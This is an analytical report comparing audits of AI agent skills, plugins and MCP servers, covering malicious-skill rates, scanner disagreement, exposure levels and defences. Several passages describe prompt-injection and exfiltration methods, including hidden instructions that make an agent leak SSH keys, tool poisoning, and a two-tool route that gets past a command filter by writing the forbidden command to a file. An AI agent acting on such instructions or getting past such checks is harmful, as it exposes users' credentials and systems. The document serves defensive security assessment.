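The 26.1% figure is the easiest to misread because Liu, Wang and colleagues use "vulnerability" for three things that their method can't reliably tell apart: malicious code, careless code, and capabilities that could cause unintended harm. A skill counts as vulnerable if it installs a package without pinning the version or asks for more access than it needs. The rate was 67.4% among skills for security testing, which often have to behave like an attacker.

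The 26.1% figure is high because the study defines a vulnerable skill broadly, not because of scanning errors. In a check against skills labelled by hand, 86.7% of the scanner's alerts were correct, and it found 82.5% of the vulnerable skills. Adjusting for both gives 26.1% × 0.867 / 0.825, or about 27%, if the checked skills resemble the rest. The study also reports that 5.2% of skills had a high-severity pattern "strongly suggesting malicious intent", but it didn't investigate the intent behind each skill.

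Snyk's audit has caused similar confusion. It found 534 skills with a critical issue and 1,467 with a less severe one, such as a password left in the text or access to a bank account. Wang and colleagues cite the 1,467 as malicious payloads, as did the title of Snyk's own blog post, but the technical report confirms only 76.

ESET's examples show that it uses the word "malicious" broadly. Its full report describes a blocked skill that read the user's Gemini API key from a settings file and used it to analyse videos, as advertised. ESET objected that the author could later change the instructions and steal the key. That risk justifies calling the skill's exposure high, but it is not evidence of an attack. Another group of blocked skills ran well-known hacking tools, which authorised security testers also use. Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces,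 ESET Warns* (2026) omitted these distinctions when it presented the count as "1 in 300 AI Agent Skills Is Directly Malicious".

### How firm the 157 cases are

Liu, Chen and colleagues set the strictest test of the five, because a skill had to do something harmful while they watched. They worked in four steps:

1. They searched all 98,380 skills for suspicious patterns in the code, and had GPT-5.2 look for manipulative instructions in the text. This left 4,287 skills.
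2. They ran each of these in an isolated container with fake credentials, using several different requests and a limit of 60 seconds.
3. Monitoring software recorded network traffic, file access and system calls. It picked out 762 skills, for example because they sent the fake credentials to an outside address.
4. Two researchers separately examined the logs and code of those 762, and both had to judge a skill malicious for it to count.

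The study calls its count of 157 malicious skills a lower bound, since malware that waits longer than a minute to act would go undetected. To estimate how many they had missed, the researchers examined 413 of the 4,130 suspected skills they had not confirmed as malicious. They classed 1.9% of this sample as missed attacks that needed more than one session. Applying that rate to all 4,130 adds about 80 malicious skills and raises the overall share to 0.24%.

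But another 93.2% of the sample contained code that had not run within the time limit, which the study calls dormant triggers. The study doesn't report how many of these would have done harm. If all of them would, the share of malicious skills would be about 4%, so the estimate depends heavily on a category the study doesn't define.

Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026) later examined the same 157 skills in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* and confirmed only 95 as malicious, which lowers the share to just under 0.1%. They judged 34 to be benign. The other 28 were either skills that could do harm their developers didn't intend or skills whose intent the reviewers couldn't determine.

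The marketplaces removed all 157 skills after Liu, Chen and colleagues reported them. Liu, Chen and colleagues take this as independent confirmation, but it is weak confirmation because a marketplace loses almost nothing by dropping one skill out of tens of thousands and has little reason to dispute a report. The disagreement between two careful teams suggests that even manual review can't determine whether many of these skills were meant to be malicious.

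### Marketplaces, removals and copies

An audit's results depend as much on which marketplace it covers as on what it checks for. Koi and Snyk examined ClawHub in early February 2026, just after the ClawHavoc attackers had uploaded hundreds of skills there. Liu, Chen and colleagues used two other catalogues, in which many of the skills are parts of ordinary software projects. Even these two differed, with 0.19% of skills confirmed as malicious on skillsmp.com and 0.08% on skills.rest.

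Koi and Snyk audited the same marketplace within days of each other. Koi counted 341 of 2,857 skills (12%) as malicious, while Snyk counted 76 of 3,984 (1.9%). The most likely reason for the difference is the amount of manual review. Koi checked every skill it flagged, while Snyk's researchers write that they didn't have time to. Snyk found critical issues in 534 skills, which could include all 341 of Koi's, but neither company has published a comparison of the two lists.

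Audits can also miss malicious skills that are no longer available. Snyk used a historical copy of ClawHub that included removed skills, and only 8 of the 76 malicious skills it confirmed were still available when it published. Liu, Wang and colleagues left out 7,353 skills, 17.3% of those they collected, because the repositories no longer existed, and they warn that malicious skills were probably overrepresented among those left out.

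Duplicate skills can inflate the count of malicious ones. Yang, Ying and colleagues started with the 703 malicious skills that *MalSkillBench* had gathered from public ClawHub repositories. Removing duplicates left 193, of which they confirmed 148. In the study by Liu, Chen and colleagues, one publisher accounted for 85 of the 157 cases. Its skills impersonated 85 different brands but shared 26 identical lines of text. Counting that publisher's skills as one case would reduce the total to 73.

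Each of the 85 copies matters when assessing users' risk, because someone browsing a catalogue can run into any of them, but together they count as one case when estimating the number of attackers. Snyk removed repeated versions of a skill but not copies under other names or accounts, and it found one party behind more than 40 similar skills.

The measured share of malicious skills also depends on the date of the scan. ESET began scanning in March with about 60,000 skills and blocked roughly 600, or 1%. By May it had blocked five times as many skills but scanned fifteen times as many, so the blocked share had fallen to about 0.3%.

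### Why most alerts are false

Scanners flag far more skills than reviewers confirm, and this would happen even with a good scanner. The best of the six that Yang, Ying and colleagues tested, a skill named skill-vetter running on the model Qwen3.6, caught 93% of malicious skills and wrongly flagged 6.3% of benign ones. Suppose a marketplace has 30,000 skills, of which 100 (1 in 300) are malicious:

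- The scanner catches 93 of the 100 malicious skills.
- It also flags 6.3% of the other 29,900, which is about 1,884.
- It therefore flags 1,977 skills in total, and only 93 of them, or 4.7%, are malicious.

Counting every flagged skill as malicious would put the malicious share of the marketplace at 6.6%, about twenty times the true share. The error rates come from test collections and would differ on a real marketplace, but counting flags greatly overstates the malicious share whenever malicious skills are rare.

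Many false alarms occur because scanners flag ordinary uses of credentials. Yang, Ying and colleagues traced 2,790 findings behind wrong alerts, and 36% concerned access to credentials or local settings. One scanner blocked clawcall, a skill that makes phone calls for the user, because it sent an API key to the service that had issued the key, which is how API keys are normally used. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026), which describes a library of skills for researchers, reports the same problem. Of 34 critical findings in its scan, 28 came from rules that fire when a skill reads an environment variable and also uses the network. The library's developers have an interest in clearing their own work, but the pattern matches what Yang, Ying and colleagues found in other people's skills.

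Scans can also flag legitimate security tools. *SkillsMetric* (2026) scored the main instruction files of 138,133 skills and flagged 1.75% of them. When its researchers read the highest-scoring ones, they found mostly legitimate tools, such as virus scanners and programs for testing a company's defences. The scoring left out the skills' scripts, so it would also have missed attacks that were only in the code.

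### How far scanners disagree

Scanners often disagree about which skills to flag, which suggests that they aren't measuring the same thing. Holzbauer and colleagues collected 238,180 skills and found that the share that failed a scan ranged from 3.8% with Socket's scanner on Skills.sh to 41.9% with OpenClaw's own scanner on ClawHub. Five scanners had all examined the same 27,111 skills from Skills.sh. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of these skills, but all five flagged only 33.

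*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison for the newest versions of 67,453 skills on ClawHub as of May 31, 2026. Three scanners check each skill. A language model then weighs their results and information about the skill's origin, and classifies the skill as clean, suspicious or malicious. It classified 206 skills, or 0.3%, as malicious.

| Scanner | What it mainly looks for | Share of all skills flagged | Share of the 206 malicious skills flagged |
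|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | Known malware in the files | 7.7% | 72.8% |
| Static analysis | Dangerous patterns in code and text | 6.6% | 12.6% |
| SkillSpector | Broad powers and misleading descriptions | 48.7% | 6.8% |

At least one scanner flagged more than half of the skills. Of these, 81.9% were flagged by only one scanner. All three flagged just 468 skills, or 0.69% of the total, only slightly more than expected by chance.

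Koc and colleagues argue that this isn't a defect, because each scanner checks for a different kind of danger. The table partly supports their argument. SkillSpector flags skills that could do a lot of damage, a category that includes many legitimate ones, while VirusTotal detects malware. However, the language model received the scanners' results before classifying the skills, so VirusTotal's good score partly reflects the model's reliance on VirusTotal.

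The verdicts also cover more than attacks on the user. One of the 206 skills helps an agent get past the tests websites use to keep out bots. ClawHub has good reason to refuse it, but the person who installs it isn't the victim.

Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, tested ClawHub's scanners against human judgement. Two reviewers read 180 skills without seeing the scan results and decided which ones deserved a closer look, a lower bar than calling them malicious. Depending on the scanner, the reviewers agreed with 51% to 75% of its flags, and it caught 22% to 61% of the skills they would have flagged. The reviewers had concerns about an estimated 24% of the skills that every scanner passed. The sample came from only 276 skills whose files the researchers could match exactly, so these rates may not hold for all of ClawHub, but they suggest that the scanners make mistakes as well as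 look for different things.

One scanner's results can also change over time. In Holzbauer and colleagues' data, collected around March, VirusTotal failed 36.2% of the ClawHub skills it had scanned. In Koc and colleagues' data from the end of May, it flagged about 8%. ClawHub grew roughly fourfold between the two dates, and the studies may have classified VirusTotal's results differently. Neither study explains the drop, and it seems unlikely that the share of skills that are actually malicious fell that much in three months.

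### Reading the repository around a skill

Most scanners examine a skill on its own. Holzbauer and colleagues tested whether the surrounding software project would explain a skill's suspicious-looking behavior. For example, a skill that reads cloud credentials seems alarming in isolation but makes sense inside a well-known tool for managing cloud servers.

The study started with 8,153 skill-repository pairs in which both Cisco's scanner and the study's own GPT-5.3 analysis had found a serious problem. It sampled 3,000 of these at random and could download the repositories for 2,887. A language model then compared each skill with the project's README and a few of its code files, and judged whether the skill fitted the project and whether the project itself seemed malicious. Only 15 of the 2,887 pairs (0.52%) remained suspicious.

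The figure in the paper's abstract, "only 0.52% remain suspicious", is a share of a sample that two scanners had already flagged, not of all 238,180 skills. The sample also contained no skills from ClawHub, which has no GitHub repositories to read and where the best-known attacks took place.

The method probably clears some malicious skills too. It gave the model at most three code files per project, and an attacker can copy a whole legitimate project along with its skill, as the TrojanPony attacker did with popular plugins. Two researchers read 18 of the flagged repositories and found all of them benign, but with a sample that small, as many as 15% of the flagged repositories could still be malicious. The result is good evidence that most alerts are false, but much weaker evidence that only 0.52% are true.

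### The chance of picking a malicious skill

A share per skill can look small until someone installs several. Let *p* be the share of malicious skills in a catalogue and *n* the number that a user installs, chosen at random. Each choice is harmless with probability 1 − *p*, so all *n* are harmless with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of getting at least one malicious skill is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For ten skills it comes to:

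| Source of *p* | *p* | Chance of at least one malicious skill in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | 157 of 98,380 | 1.6% |
| ESET | 1 in 300 | 3% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (Snyk) | 76 of 3,984 | 18% |
| Koi | 341 of 2,857 | 72% |

The formula's accuracy depends on the share used for *p*. The 26.1% from Liu, Wang and colleagues gives a 95% chance of installing at least one skill with a weakness, which is much less alarming than installing a malicious one. Pandey and colleagues flagged 5.4% of 6,309 listings, but that share isn't the right value for *p* either, because it includes skills they judged merely suspicious.

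Users favor popular skills rather than choosing at random. Xiong and Zhang found that the most popular tenth of ClawHub's skills received 46.9% of all downloads, while the less popular half received 18.8%. Most malicious skills are probably among the many that few people download. Snyk found no critical issues in the 100 most-used skills on Skills.sh, so a developer who installs only those faces a much lower risk than the table suggests. But popularity doesn't guarantee that a skill is safe, since Zenity found a malicious one in a registry's top 150.

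Attackers also choose names and topics that people search for, which puts some users at above-average risk. *MalSkillBench* attributes the malicious skills it gathered to a few large campaigns, and a campaign tends to concentrate on certain subjects, as ClawHavoc did on cryptocurrency. If one skill in a set of search results belongs to a campaign, the others are more likely to belong to it too. The formula therefore fails for anyone who picks several skills from the same results, because the skills' chances of being malicious are not independent.

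Suppose, for example, that 1 in 300 skills is malicious overall, but all the malicious ones are in a category that makes up a tenth of the catalogue, so 1 in 30 skills there is malicious. A user who installs ten skills from that category has a 29% chance of getting at least one malicious skill. If a tenth of users do this and the rest avoid the category, the average risk is 2.9%, close to the 3% in the table, even though each user's actual risk is either 29% or zero.

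The share of malicious skills in a marketplace can also jump when a campaign begins and drop when the marketplace removes the campaign's skills. Koi's 72% applied to a random pick from ClawHub in the first days of February 2026. It is a poor guide to the same marketplace in May, when ClawHub's own system labelled 0.3% of skills malicious.

### Who did the counting

Snyk and ESET, like Koi, sell protection against the threat they measured, so neither gains from defining "malicious" narrowly. Snyk's report recommends its own scanner, and ESET's promotes its AI Skills Checker. According to Tech Edition's *ESET commits €40 million to AI security*, ESET cited its skill counts when it announced that investment.

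ClawHub's operator, by contrast, benefits from a low malicious share, which makes the marketplace look safe. Koc and colleagues work for that operator, the OpenClaw Foundation, and for NVIDIA, which makes SkillSpector. Their argument that scanners complement each other defends SkillSpector, which flags almost half of all skills. However, they published the data, so others can check the comparison.

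Some academic studies have such ties too. In the study that produced the 26.1% figure, the first author listed an affiliation with Quantstamp, a security company that has a skill scanner. The later USENIX paper lists only university affiliations. Some of the *MalSkills* researchers work for the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group, and the team was testing its own detector, which looks better the more malicious skills it finds. Holzbauer and colleagues had public funding and university posts, but their proposed method looks better the more false alarms existing scanners raise. The teams led by Yang and by Xiong list no company affiliations, and both concluded that the scanners are less reliable than their labels suggest.

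These interests don't predict the results very well. Snyk and Koi had the same reason to find many malicious skills on the same marketplace, but the share Koi found was six times Snyk's.

### Harmed machines

These audits count skills whether or not anyone installed them, so they don't measure how many machines malicious skills have harmed. Liu, Chen and colleagues observed harmful behaviour directly, but in their own containers and with fake credentials.

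Download counts are too unreliable to show how many computers malicious skills have reached. ESET may be better placed than most to measure this, because its software runs on customers' computers and could record where a malicious skill turned up. But its published figures give the number of skills it blocked, not how many customers had one or whether the skill had already run. AIR's count of about 26,000 agents came closer to measuring reach, but its test script did no damage.

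## How much access ordinary add-ons bring

An add-on can put a developer at risk even if its author means no harm. The Slack and conversation-history skills in Gandhi and colleagues' study weren't designed to steal anything, yet an attacker could use the pair against the user through a hidden instruction. A count of malicious skills leaves out cases like this because it depends on the author's intent. Skills with high exposure, whatever their author's intent, are much more common than malicious ones.

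### What ordinary skills can do

Pandey and colleagues measured intent and exposure separately for the same 6,309 skills, of which 3,947 came from skillsmp.com and 2,362 from ClawHub. In July and August 2026 they put the skills through four steps:

1. A language model, usually Claude Haiku 4.5, read every file in the skill. It listed what the skill could do and looked for signs of malice and of exposure, which the researchers scored on separate scales.
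2. An automated check looked up the packages and repositories that the skill depends on and recorded whether it pinned them.
3. An agent ran the skill in a sandbox that recorded its processes, tool calls and network traffic. All but three skills went through this step.
4. Another model, usually Gemini 3.1 Pro, assessed the recording.

Liu, Chen and colleagues had detonated only skills that already looked suspicious. Running nearly everything gives a better picture of ordinary skills.

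| Capability found in the skill's files | Share of skills |
|---|---|
| Running shell commands | About 50% |
| Reading files | 35% |
| Writing files | 31% |
| Sending data over the network | 31% |
| Accessing credentials | 13% |

The shell figure matters most because a shell can usually do everything else in the table. The 13% for credentials includes only skills whose files show evidence of credential access, but many of the others could have the agent read a key through the shell.

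Some combinations of capabilities are riskier than any one alone. Of the 6,309 skills, 397 had both credential access and outbound network access, which together could let a skill send a key off the machine. A total of 628 could reach private data, read text from untrusted sources and send data out. This is the route from the example of the file searcher and the status poster, but within a single skill. The researchers counted these as possible routes and did not observe a leak through them.

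### High exposure without malice

The main result comes from comparing the two scores:

| Exposure level | Judged benign | Flagged as suspicious or malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 3,658 | 0 |
| Medium | 1,007 | 23 |
| High | 745 | 127 |
| Critical | 561 | 188 |
| Total | 5,971 | 338 |

At the two highest access levels, 1,306 skills were benign and 315 were flagged. A marketplace that rejected every flagged skill would still offer about four in five of the skills at those levels.

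Undetected malware can't explain most of this gap. The researchers read 140 randomly chosen benign skills in full and found no missed threats, which suggests that at most about 2.1% of the skills labeled benign were malicious. Even if all of those were among the 1,306 with high or critical exposure, about 1,180 benign skills would remain in that group.

The count of 338 flagged skills, 5.4% of the total, is less certain. Around a third of the skills with any sign of a threat were openly published hacking tools, not covert malware. The human review of flagged skills was unfinished, so nobody knows how many flags were correct. Any false alarms among the 315 would widen the gap.

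Choosing popular skills doesn't reduce exposure. On ClawHub, the share of skills with notable exposure rose from 62.4% in the least downloaded group to 69.6% in the most downloaded. On skillsmp.com, it rose from 35.5% in the group with the fewest stars to 42.6% in the group with the most. This is probably because popular skills do more.

### What skill authors declare

A developer might hope to learn what a skill can do from its allowed-tools list, although that list only removes approval prompts. Pandey and colleagues could read the header of 6,061 skills, and only 770 of them (12.7%) listed any tools. The researchers compared each list with the capabilities they had found in the skill's files:

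| How the list compared with the skill | Skills | Share of the 770 |
|---|---|---|
| It left something out | 300 | 39% |
| It included something the skill didn't need | 147 | 19% |
| It did both | 157 | 20% |
| It matched | 166 | 22% |

In total, 457 lists (59%) understated what the skill could do, most often by leaving out shell or network access. The comparison excluded credentials and environment variables, which the format can't list.

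An incomplete list can be careful and honest, because an author who wants users to confirm every shell command should leave the shell off it. The 304 lists with unneeded tools are worse for the user in one respect, because they remove prompts for no benefit. An incomplete list does harm when a reviewer mistakes it for a summary of the skill, as may happen. This would be more common on ClawHub, where 88% of the lists left something out, than on skillsmp.com, where 31% did.

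Of the 2,871 skills that declared dependencies, 2,830 (99%) had at least one that wasn't pinned, so the code it brings in could change later. The check also found 75 skills with a dependency on a host that somebody else might be able to take over.

### What reading and running each miss

*Static analysis*, which means examining files without running them, found many more problems than detonation did, and the two methods often disagreed:

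| Flagged by | Skills with a threat | Skills with an exposure problem |
|---|---|---|
| Both methods | 11 | 978 |
| Static analysis only | 292 | 1,653 |
| Detonation only | 33 | 708 |
| Either method | 336 | 3,339 |

Detonation misses whatever the agent doesn't do during the test. Some skills contained a set-up script that permanently changes the agent's settings, but the agent never ran it because no other file in the skill mentioned it. Static analysis also found unvetted third-party components in 703 skills, while detonation found them in one. Such components are visible in the text even if the agent never uses them.

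Static analysis can show that a skill is able to read a key and contact a server, but not whether the key would leave the machine. Detonation, which means running the skill and observing what it does, can record the transfer. Detonation reported sensitive data crossing a trust boundary in 1,066 skills, compared with 809 for static analysis, though in many of the 809 static analysis had found only a possible route.

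Detonation reported only three kinds of threat, and two of these were already known to cause false alarms, so the small overlap on threats doesn't mean that each method finds many real attacks that the other misses.

A recording may also capture the agent's habits instead of the skill's behaviour. In a smaller batch, the researchers ran the agent without the skill for comparison, and it used the shell and read environment variables every time. Across the whole study, the recordings show shell use and environment reads for 518 skills each. The researchers also used a different model for static analysis on 518 skills. The match suggests that one batch's set-up may have produced these counts, so the shell count is weak evidence that only one skill in twelve uses a shell.

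### How reliable the figures are

Pandey and colleagues chose skills by popularity, not at random, and left out both the most popular ones and those that hardly anyone uses. One publisher supplied 266 of the skills. The percentages therefore may not hold for either marketplace as a whole.

Language models produced the capability labels and the scores. When the researchers scanned 89 skills again, 84% received the same verdict. Most of the skills that changed were already close to the line between verdicts, but two benign skills were flagged the second time.

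Three of the five authors work for Metano Labs, which built and runs the scanner. No outside party has evaluated the scanner, and the company has not released its scoring rules or full results. The capability counts are easier to interpret than the exposure levels, which depend on those rules. Still, errors at the rate seen in the rescans would probably not reverse a four-to-one gap.

### Settings that widen access

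Developers also increase exposure through their own settings. Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues (2026), in *Scanning the Harness*, examined 2,660 agent set-ups in public GitHub repositories, each with at least two kinds of component, such as skills and MCP settings. They found three kinds of exposure:

- 260 set-ups (9.8%) started an MCP server from a package without pinning its version. Among the 1,063 set-ups with any MCP settings, the share was 24.5%.
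- 101 set-ups (3.8%) contained a skill that pre-approved broad use of tools.
- 67 set-ups (2.5%) had settings that pre-approved every shell command, or a program that can run almost any code.

Altogether, 409 set-ups (15.4%) had at least one of these. The paper's earlier title called its findings "supply-chain defects", while the revised version calls them "configuration exposures". The newer term is more accurate, since a team may have good reasons to approve all commands inside a sandbox.

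The researchers also had to remove 62 findings because they had misunderstood how Claude Code handles permissions. They had counted blanket approval of find, a program that searches for files, as approval to run anything, because find can start other programs. But Claude Code doesn't extend the approval to that use. The scanner and a separate program written to check it had both made the same assumption, so their agreement didn't prove that the findings were right.

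An experimental rule searched the set-ups for routes by which one component could pass credentials to another that sends them out. It flagged six repositories, but none had a real leak. Five used a key with the service that issued it, and in the sixth the rule misclassified code that counts text tokens as credential access. Many of the 397 skills with both credential and network access are probably just as ordinary.

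Kapner and colleagues examined only the settings declared in the files, not whether anyone had loaded them or whether a company policy overrode them. Their search also favoured repositories that advertise their agent set-up, so settings at private companies may differ.

### Harm from settings without an attacker

An honest skill can also do harm because of how a user has configured the agent. Nöther, Singla and Radanovic (2026), in *CONTRA*, tested this on the 473 most downloaded skills in a ClawHub dataset:

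1. A language model proposed two to five harmful actions for each skill, 1,590 in total. They ranged from deleting large numbers of messages to turning a speaker up to an unsafe volume.
2. For each action, an automated search tried up to 125 versions of the agent's settings, such as its personality, its memory and its list of regular tasks. The settings were supposed to look harmless and not request the action.
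3. An agent running Google's open model Gemma 4 worked with simulated tools, so no real harm could occur.
4. Another model judged whether the agent had taken the harmful action.

The search succeeded for 39.2% of the actions, and 75.1% of the skills had at least one success. The second figure is high partly because skills averaged 3.4 actions each and needed only one success to be counted. At that average, if each action had an independent 39.2% chance of success, about 81% of skills would have at least one.

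Neither figure measures the chance of harm in normal use. A successful search took an average of eight rounds, with five new versions in each. Pandey and colleagues rightly distinguish the results of such a search from the exposure of a skill in a default installation. The experiment used only open models, so it doesn't show how the strongest commercial models would behave.

Of the successful settings, 68.7% involved a change to the list of tasks the agent performs at regular intervals. The agent seldom asked the user for confirmation while working on these tasks, so a developer who schedules an agent to tidy files or messages loses a check that would normally occur in a conversation.

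### Flaws in MCP servers

Surveys of MCP servers give very different results because they count different things. *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) recorded which system functions the servers' code uses. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) searched the code of servers in the official MCP registry for risky patterns. *My Credentials, Please* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) looked for tools that could read files outside their stated purpose. *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) also searched for flaws that appear only when an agent uses several of a server's tools together. *VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) counted only flaws that were triggered through an agent.

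| Survey | Servers examined | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 2,562 | Use of system functions | 56% used the network, 48% system functions such as starting programs, 24% files |
| Kraishan | 14,353 | Patterns that suggest a serious weakness | 11.1%, or about 7.6% after correction for false alarms |
| Huang and colleagues | 4,806 | File access in servers not classified as file tools | 787 (16.4%); separate tests confirmed 150 flaws |
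| Zha and colleagues | 10,121 | Possible flaws reported by their tool | 27,123 reports; 124 of 150 checked reports confirmed |
| Sun and colleagues | 39,884 | New flaws triggered through an agent | 106 |

Li and colleagues describe their counts as threats, but the figures are closer to the capability counts for skills than to a count of flaws, because a server that connects an agent to an online service has to use the network.

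Kraishan shows how much false alarms can distort a survey. The scanner flagged 1.06% of servers for command injection, a flaw that lets an outsider's text run as a command. Only 7 of the 42 flags in a hand-checked sample were real, which reduces the estimate to 0.18%. Most of the remaining serious weaknesses involved servers that accept network connections without checking who is connecting. These corrections rely on the judgement of one person, who labelled all the samples.

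The same census found no obvious *tool poisoning*, which means hiding instructions for the model in a tool's description. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) cites an earlier study that reported it in 5.5% of 1,899 servers. At that rate, the census would have included about 790 cases. Kraishan's scanner could have missed disguised wording, but such a large gap suggests that the two studies used the term differently or that the earlier scanner raised many false alarms. The SANDWORM_MODE malware did use tool poisoning, but it installed its server directly instead of publishing it in the registry.

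Zha and colleagues describe a flaw that needs two tools. One runs commands but refuses any that contain certain dangerous words, and the other writes files. An attacker who can direct the agent could have it write the forbidden command into a file and then run the file. The researchers confirmed 19 such combinations in 9 of 100 sampled servers. In all 19, the last tool did not cause the harm when used alone, so reviewing each tool separately could have missed the problem.

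Zha and colleagues counted 27,123 reports, most of them unconfirmed. Sun and colleagues counted only 106 flaws, partly because they searched for just three types and demonstrated every flaw they counted. The teams also define flaws differently. Zha and colleagues treat any tool that runs whatever command it receives as a vulnerability, while Sun and colleagues exclude such tools if running commands is their purpose.

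Sun and colleagues' count is probably too low even for the three types they looked for. Their scanner missed 10 of the 130 vulnerable servers in their test, but the 130 included 67 whose flaws the scanner itself had discovered. If all 10 misses were among the other 63, the scanner missed about 16% of the servers whose flaws other people had found.

Public vulnerability records contain far fewer cases than any of these scans found. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) started with 119 CVE records and confirmed 24 as MCP flaws by February 2026, most of them rated high or critical. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) also used projects' own security reports and found 53 flaws in 45 servers. These numbers depend on how many people have looked for and reported flaws.

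*Exposed by Design* (2026) tested 414 servers on the public internet in July 2026 and found 68 vulnerabilities worth reporting. Of those servers, 91.8% lacked OAuth, a standard way to control who may connect. A server on a developer's own machine often accepts no network connections, so this percentage is weak evidence about workstations.

### Whether high exposure is a defect

The main objection to measuring exposure is that add-ons need access to be useful. An agent can't run a project's tests without running commands, and a skill that deploys software needs credentials for the servers it deploys to. Koc and colleagues argue that a high-risk skill can be legitimate if its author documents and signs it and people use it in a suitable setting. On this view, the 1,306 benign skills with high or critical exposure may simply need the access they have.

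Exposure alone doesn't make an add-on defective. A better test is whether the add-on uses more access than the user's request requires. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to 68,312 skills. It describes a skill that analyses a code repository, collects details of the user's machine and sends a report to an outside address. These steps are appropriate if the user asked to share the report with those details included, but collecting the details and sending the report exceed a request for only a summary of recent changes.

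The researchers generated realistic requests for each skill and examined any action that seemed excessive. An action counted as excessive if the request didn't authorise it, or if the agent could finish the task without it. They found at least one such action in 6,590 skills, or 9.6%.

The true share may be lower than 9.6%. On 200 hand-labelled skills, half of them with excessive actions, the tool achieved an F1 score of 94.53%, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. That score is possible only if the tool flagged 95 of the 100 skills with excessive actions and 6 of the 100 without. If it made errors at the same rates across all the skills, the true share would be about 4%. Six false alarms are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely, but a large part of the 9.6% could be mistaken.

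Huang and colleagues tested unnecessary access more directly. One of their cases was Anthropic's MCP server for git, which had a tool for adding files to the next saved version of a project. The tool didn't check that a file belonged to the project. A hidden instruction could therefore have made the agent add an SSH key and then display the pending changes, including the key. Anthropic has since fixed this.

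For each of the 150 confirmed flaws, the researchers repeated the attack in a sandbox that allowed only the files the tool appeared to need. The attack failed, and a normal request still worked. That request did not need the extra access, though other legitimate uses might have. A language model helped decide which files each tool needed, and nobody has measured how accurate those decisions are.

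Even access that passes such a test becomes dangerous if an attacker takes over the author's account.

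## Vetting add-ons and limiting what they can do

Some defences try to keep a bad add-on off the developer's machine, and others limit the damage once it runs. An add-on meets them in roughly this order:

| Defence | What it can stop | What it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketplace scanning | Known malware and familiar tricks | New attacks, later changes, risky combinations | False alarms |
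| Verified publishers | Impersonation | Hijacked accounts and honest mistakes | Slower publishing |
| Internal catalogue | Unreviewed add-ons and updates | Whatever the reviewers miss | Reviewers' time |
| Waiting period | Attacks that somebody else discovers quickly | Slow attacks | Late security fixes |
| Sandbox | Access to files outside the boundary | Everything inside it | Set-up work, and tools that stop working |
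| Outbound network limits | Sending data to unknown servers | Leaks through permitted services | Blocked downloads and connections |
| Credentials kept outside the session | Theft of the keys | Misuse of the keys during the session | More set-up |
| Monitoring | Theft that continues unnoticed | Damage done before anyone responds | Alerts to investigate |

### Marketplace scanning

*SkillProbe* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in early 2026 ClawHub scanned skills with VirusTotal and a language model that read each skill's code. The scan looked for known malware, passwords written into the files and obvious prompt injection. It couldn't check whether a skill's documentation matched its code, or what the skill might do when combined with others. By the end of May ClawHub had added SkillSpector, which also examines one skill at a time.

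Scanner makers have to trade missed attacks against false alarms. Gandhi and colleagues compared five scanners, including their own, on 556 labelled cases. SkillSieve wrongly flagged 0.60% of the safe skills but caught 55.38% of the harmful ones. The researchers' own scanner caught 95.90% of the harmful skills and wrongly flagged 4.22% of the safe ones. Much of its accuracy comes from a second step that checks each finding against the skill's text. In a separate test, this step reduced the false-alarm rate from 33.5% to 4.6%.

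Researchers have got test skills past the marketplaces' scanners, so a pass is only weak evidence that a skill is safe.

Anthropic runs a community marketplace for third-party plugins, but users have to add the marketplace themselves. Anthropic screens each plugin automatically before listing it and pins it to one commit. Kapner's statements for Red Hat that the Claude Code ecosystem has no central vetting and no pinning are therefore too broad. They are more accurate for the independent marketplaces that anyone can set up.

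### Verified publishers

In May 2026 Anthropic opened a plugin directory on GitHub. Every submission goes through automated screening, and plugins that also pass a stricter human review get an "Anthropic Verified" badge, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic launches official Claude Code plugin directory on GitHub* (2026), which summarises another outlet's report. Anthropic still tells users to read a plugin's source code, because a listed plugin may install other software.

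Checking the publisher's identity could have exposed the fake Postmark server, but it would not have caught the altered Claude Code extension, which carried the genuine identifier, or the design weakness in Hookify.

Publishers can make their own releases harder to hijack. Kapner's advice is that no single person should be able to change a plugin:

- A second person reviews every change, and two people review changes to the files that control publishing.
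- Only a protected version tag can start a release.
- The registry gives the release job a short-lived token, so there is no permanent publishing key to steal.

Kapner admits that reviewing every change can feel like a formality on a small project. The short-lived token helps only if the publisher has revoked the old permanent ones, which Cline had failed to do.

Packages released this way can carry provenance based on Sigstore, an open-source signing system that records each signature in a public log. Both PyPI and npm accept this provenance. But someone has to act when it is missing, and npm did not act when the malicious Nx and Cline releases lacked it.

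### Internal catalogues

A company can allow only add-ons that its staff have reviewed. Two products for storing software packages now support this. Posit's *NEW support for distributing AI Agent Plugins in Package Manager* announces private catalogues of approved plugins, starting with version 2026.06.0, and Posit's *AI Agent Plugins* explains that developers install from a read-only address. JFrog's *Agent Plugins Repositories* promises that nobody can alter a version once it is stored. If the company stores the reviewed files itself, an author's update or a change of owner has no effect until someone imports the new version.

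A catalogue protects little if developers can install plugins from elsewhere. Both Claude Code and GitHub Copilot have a setting that restricts plugins to listed marketplaces. In Claude Code, the setting also applies to updates, so a developer can't keep using a marketplace added before the policy, according to PromptArmor's *Claude managed-settings.json · Codex requirements.toml*. If the administrator sets no list, there are no restrictions. GitHub (2026) released the Copilot version as a public preview on June 25. By August, GitHub was making one public marketplace, Awesome Copilot, available by default.

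Administrators can easily end up with less protection than they intended. Anthropic's *Managed settings* describes three ways this can happen in Claude Code:

- A company can restrict MCP servers to an approved list. If it turns on the restriction but supplies no list, Claude Code loads every server that isn't explicitly blocked.
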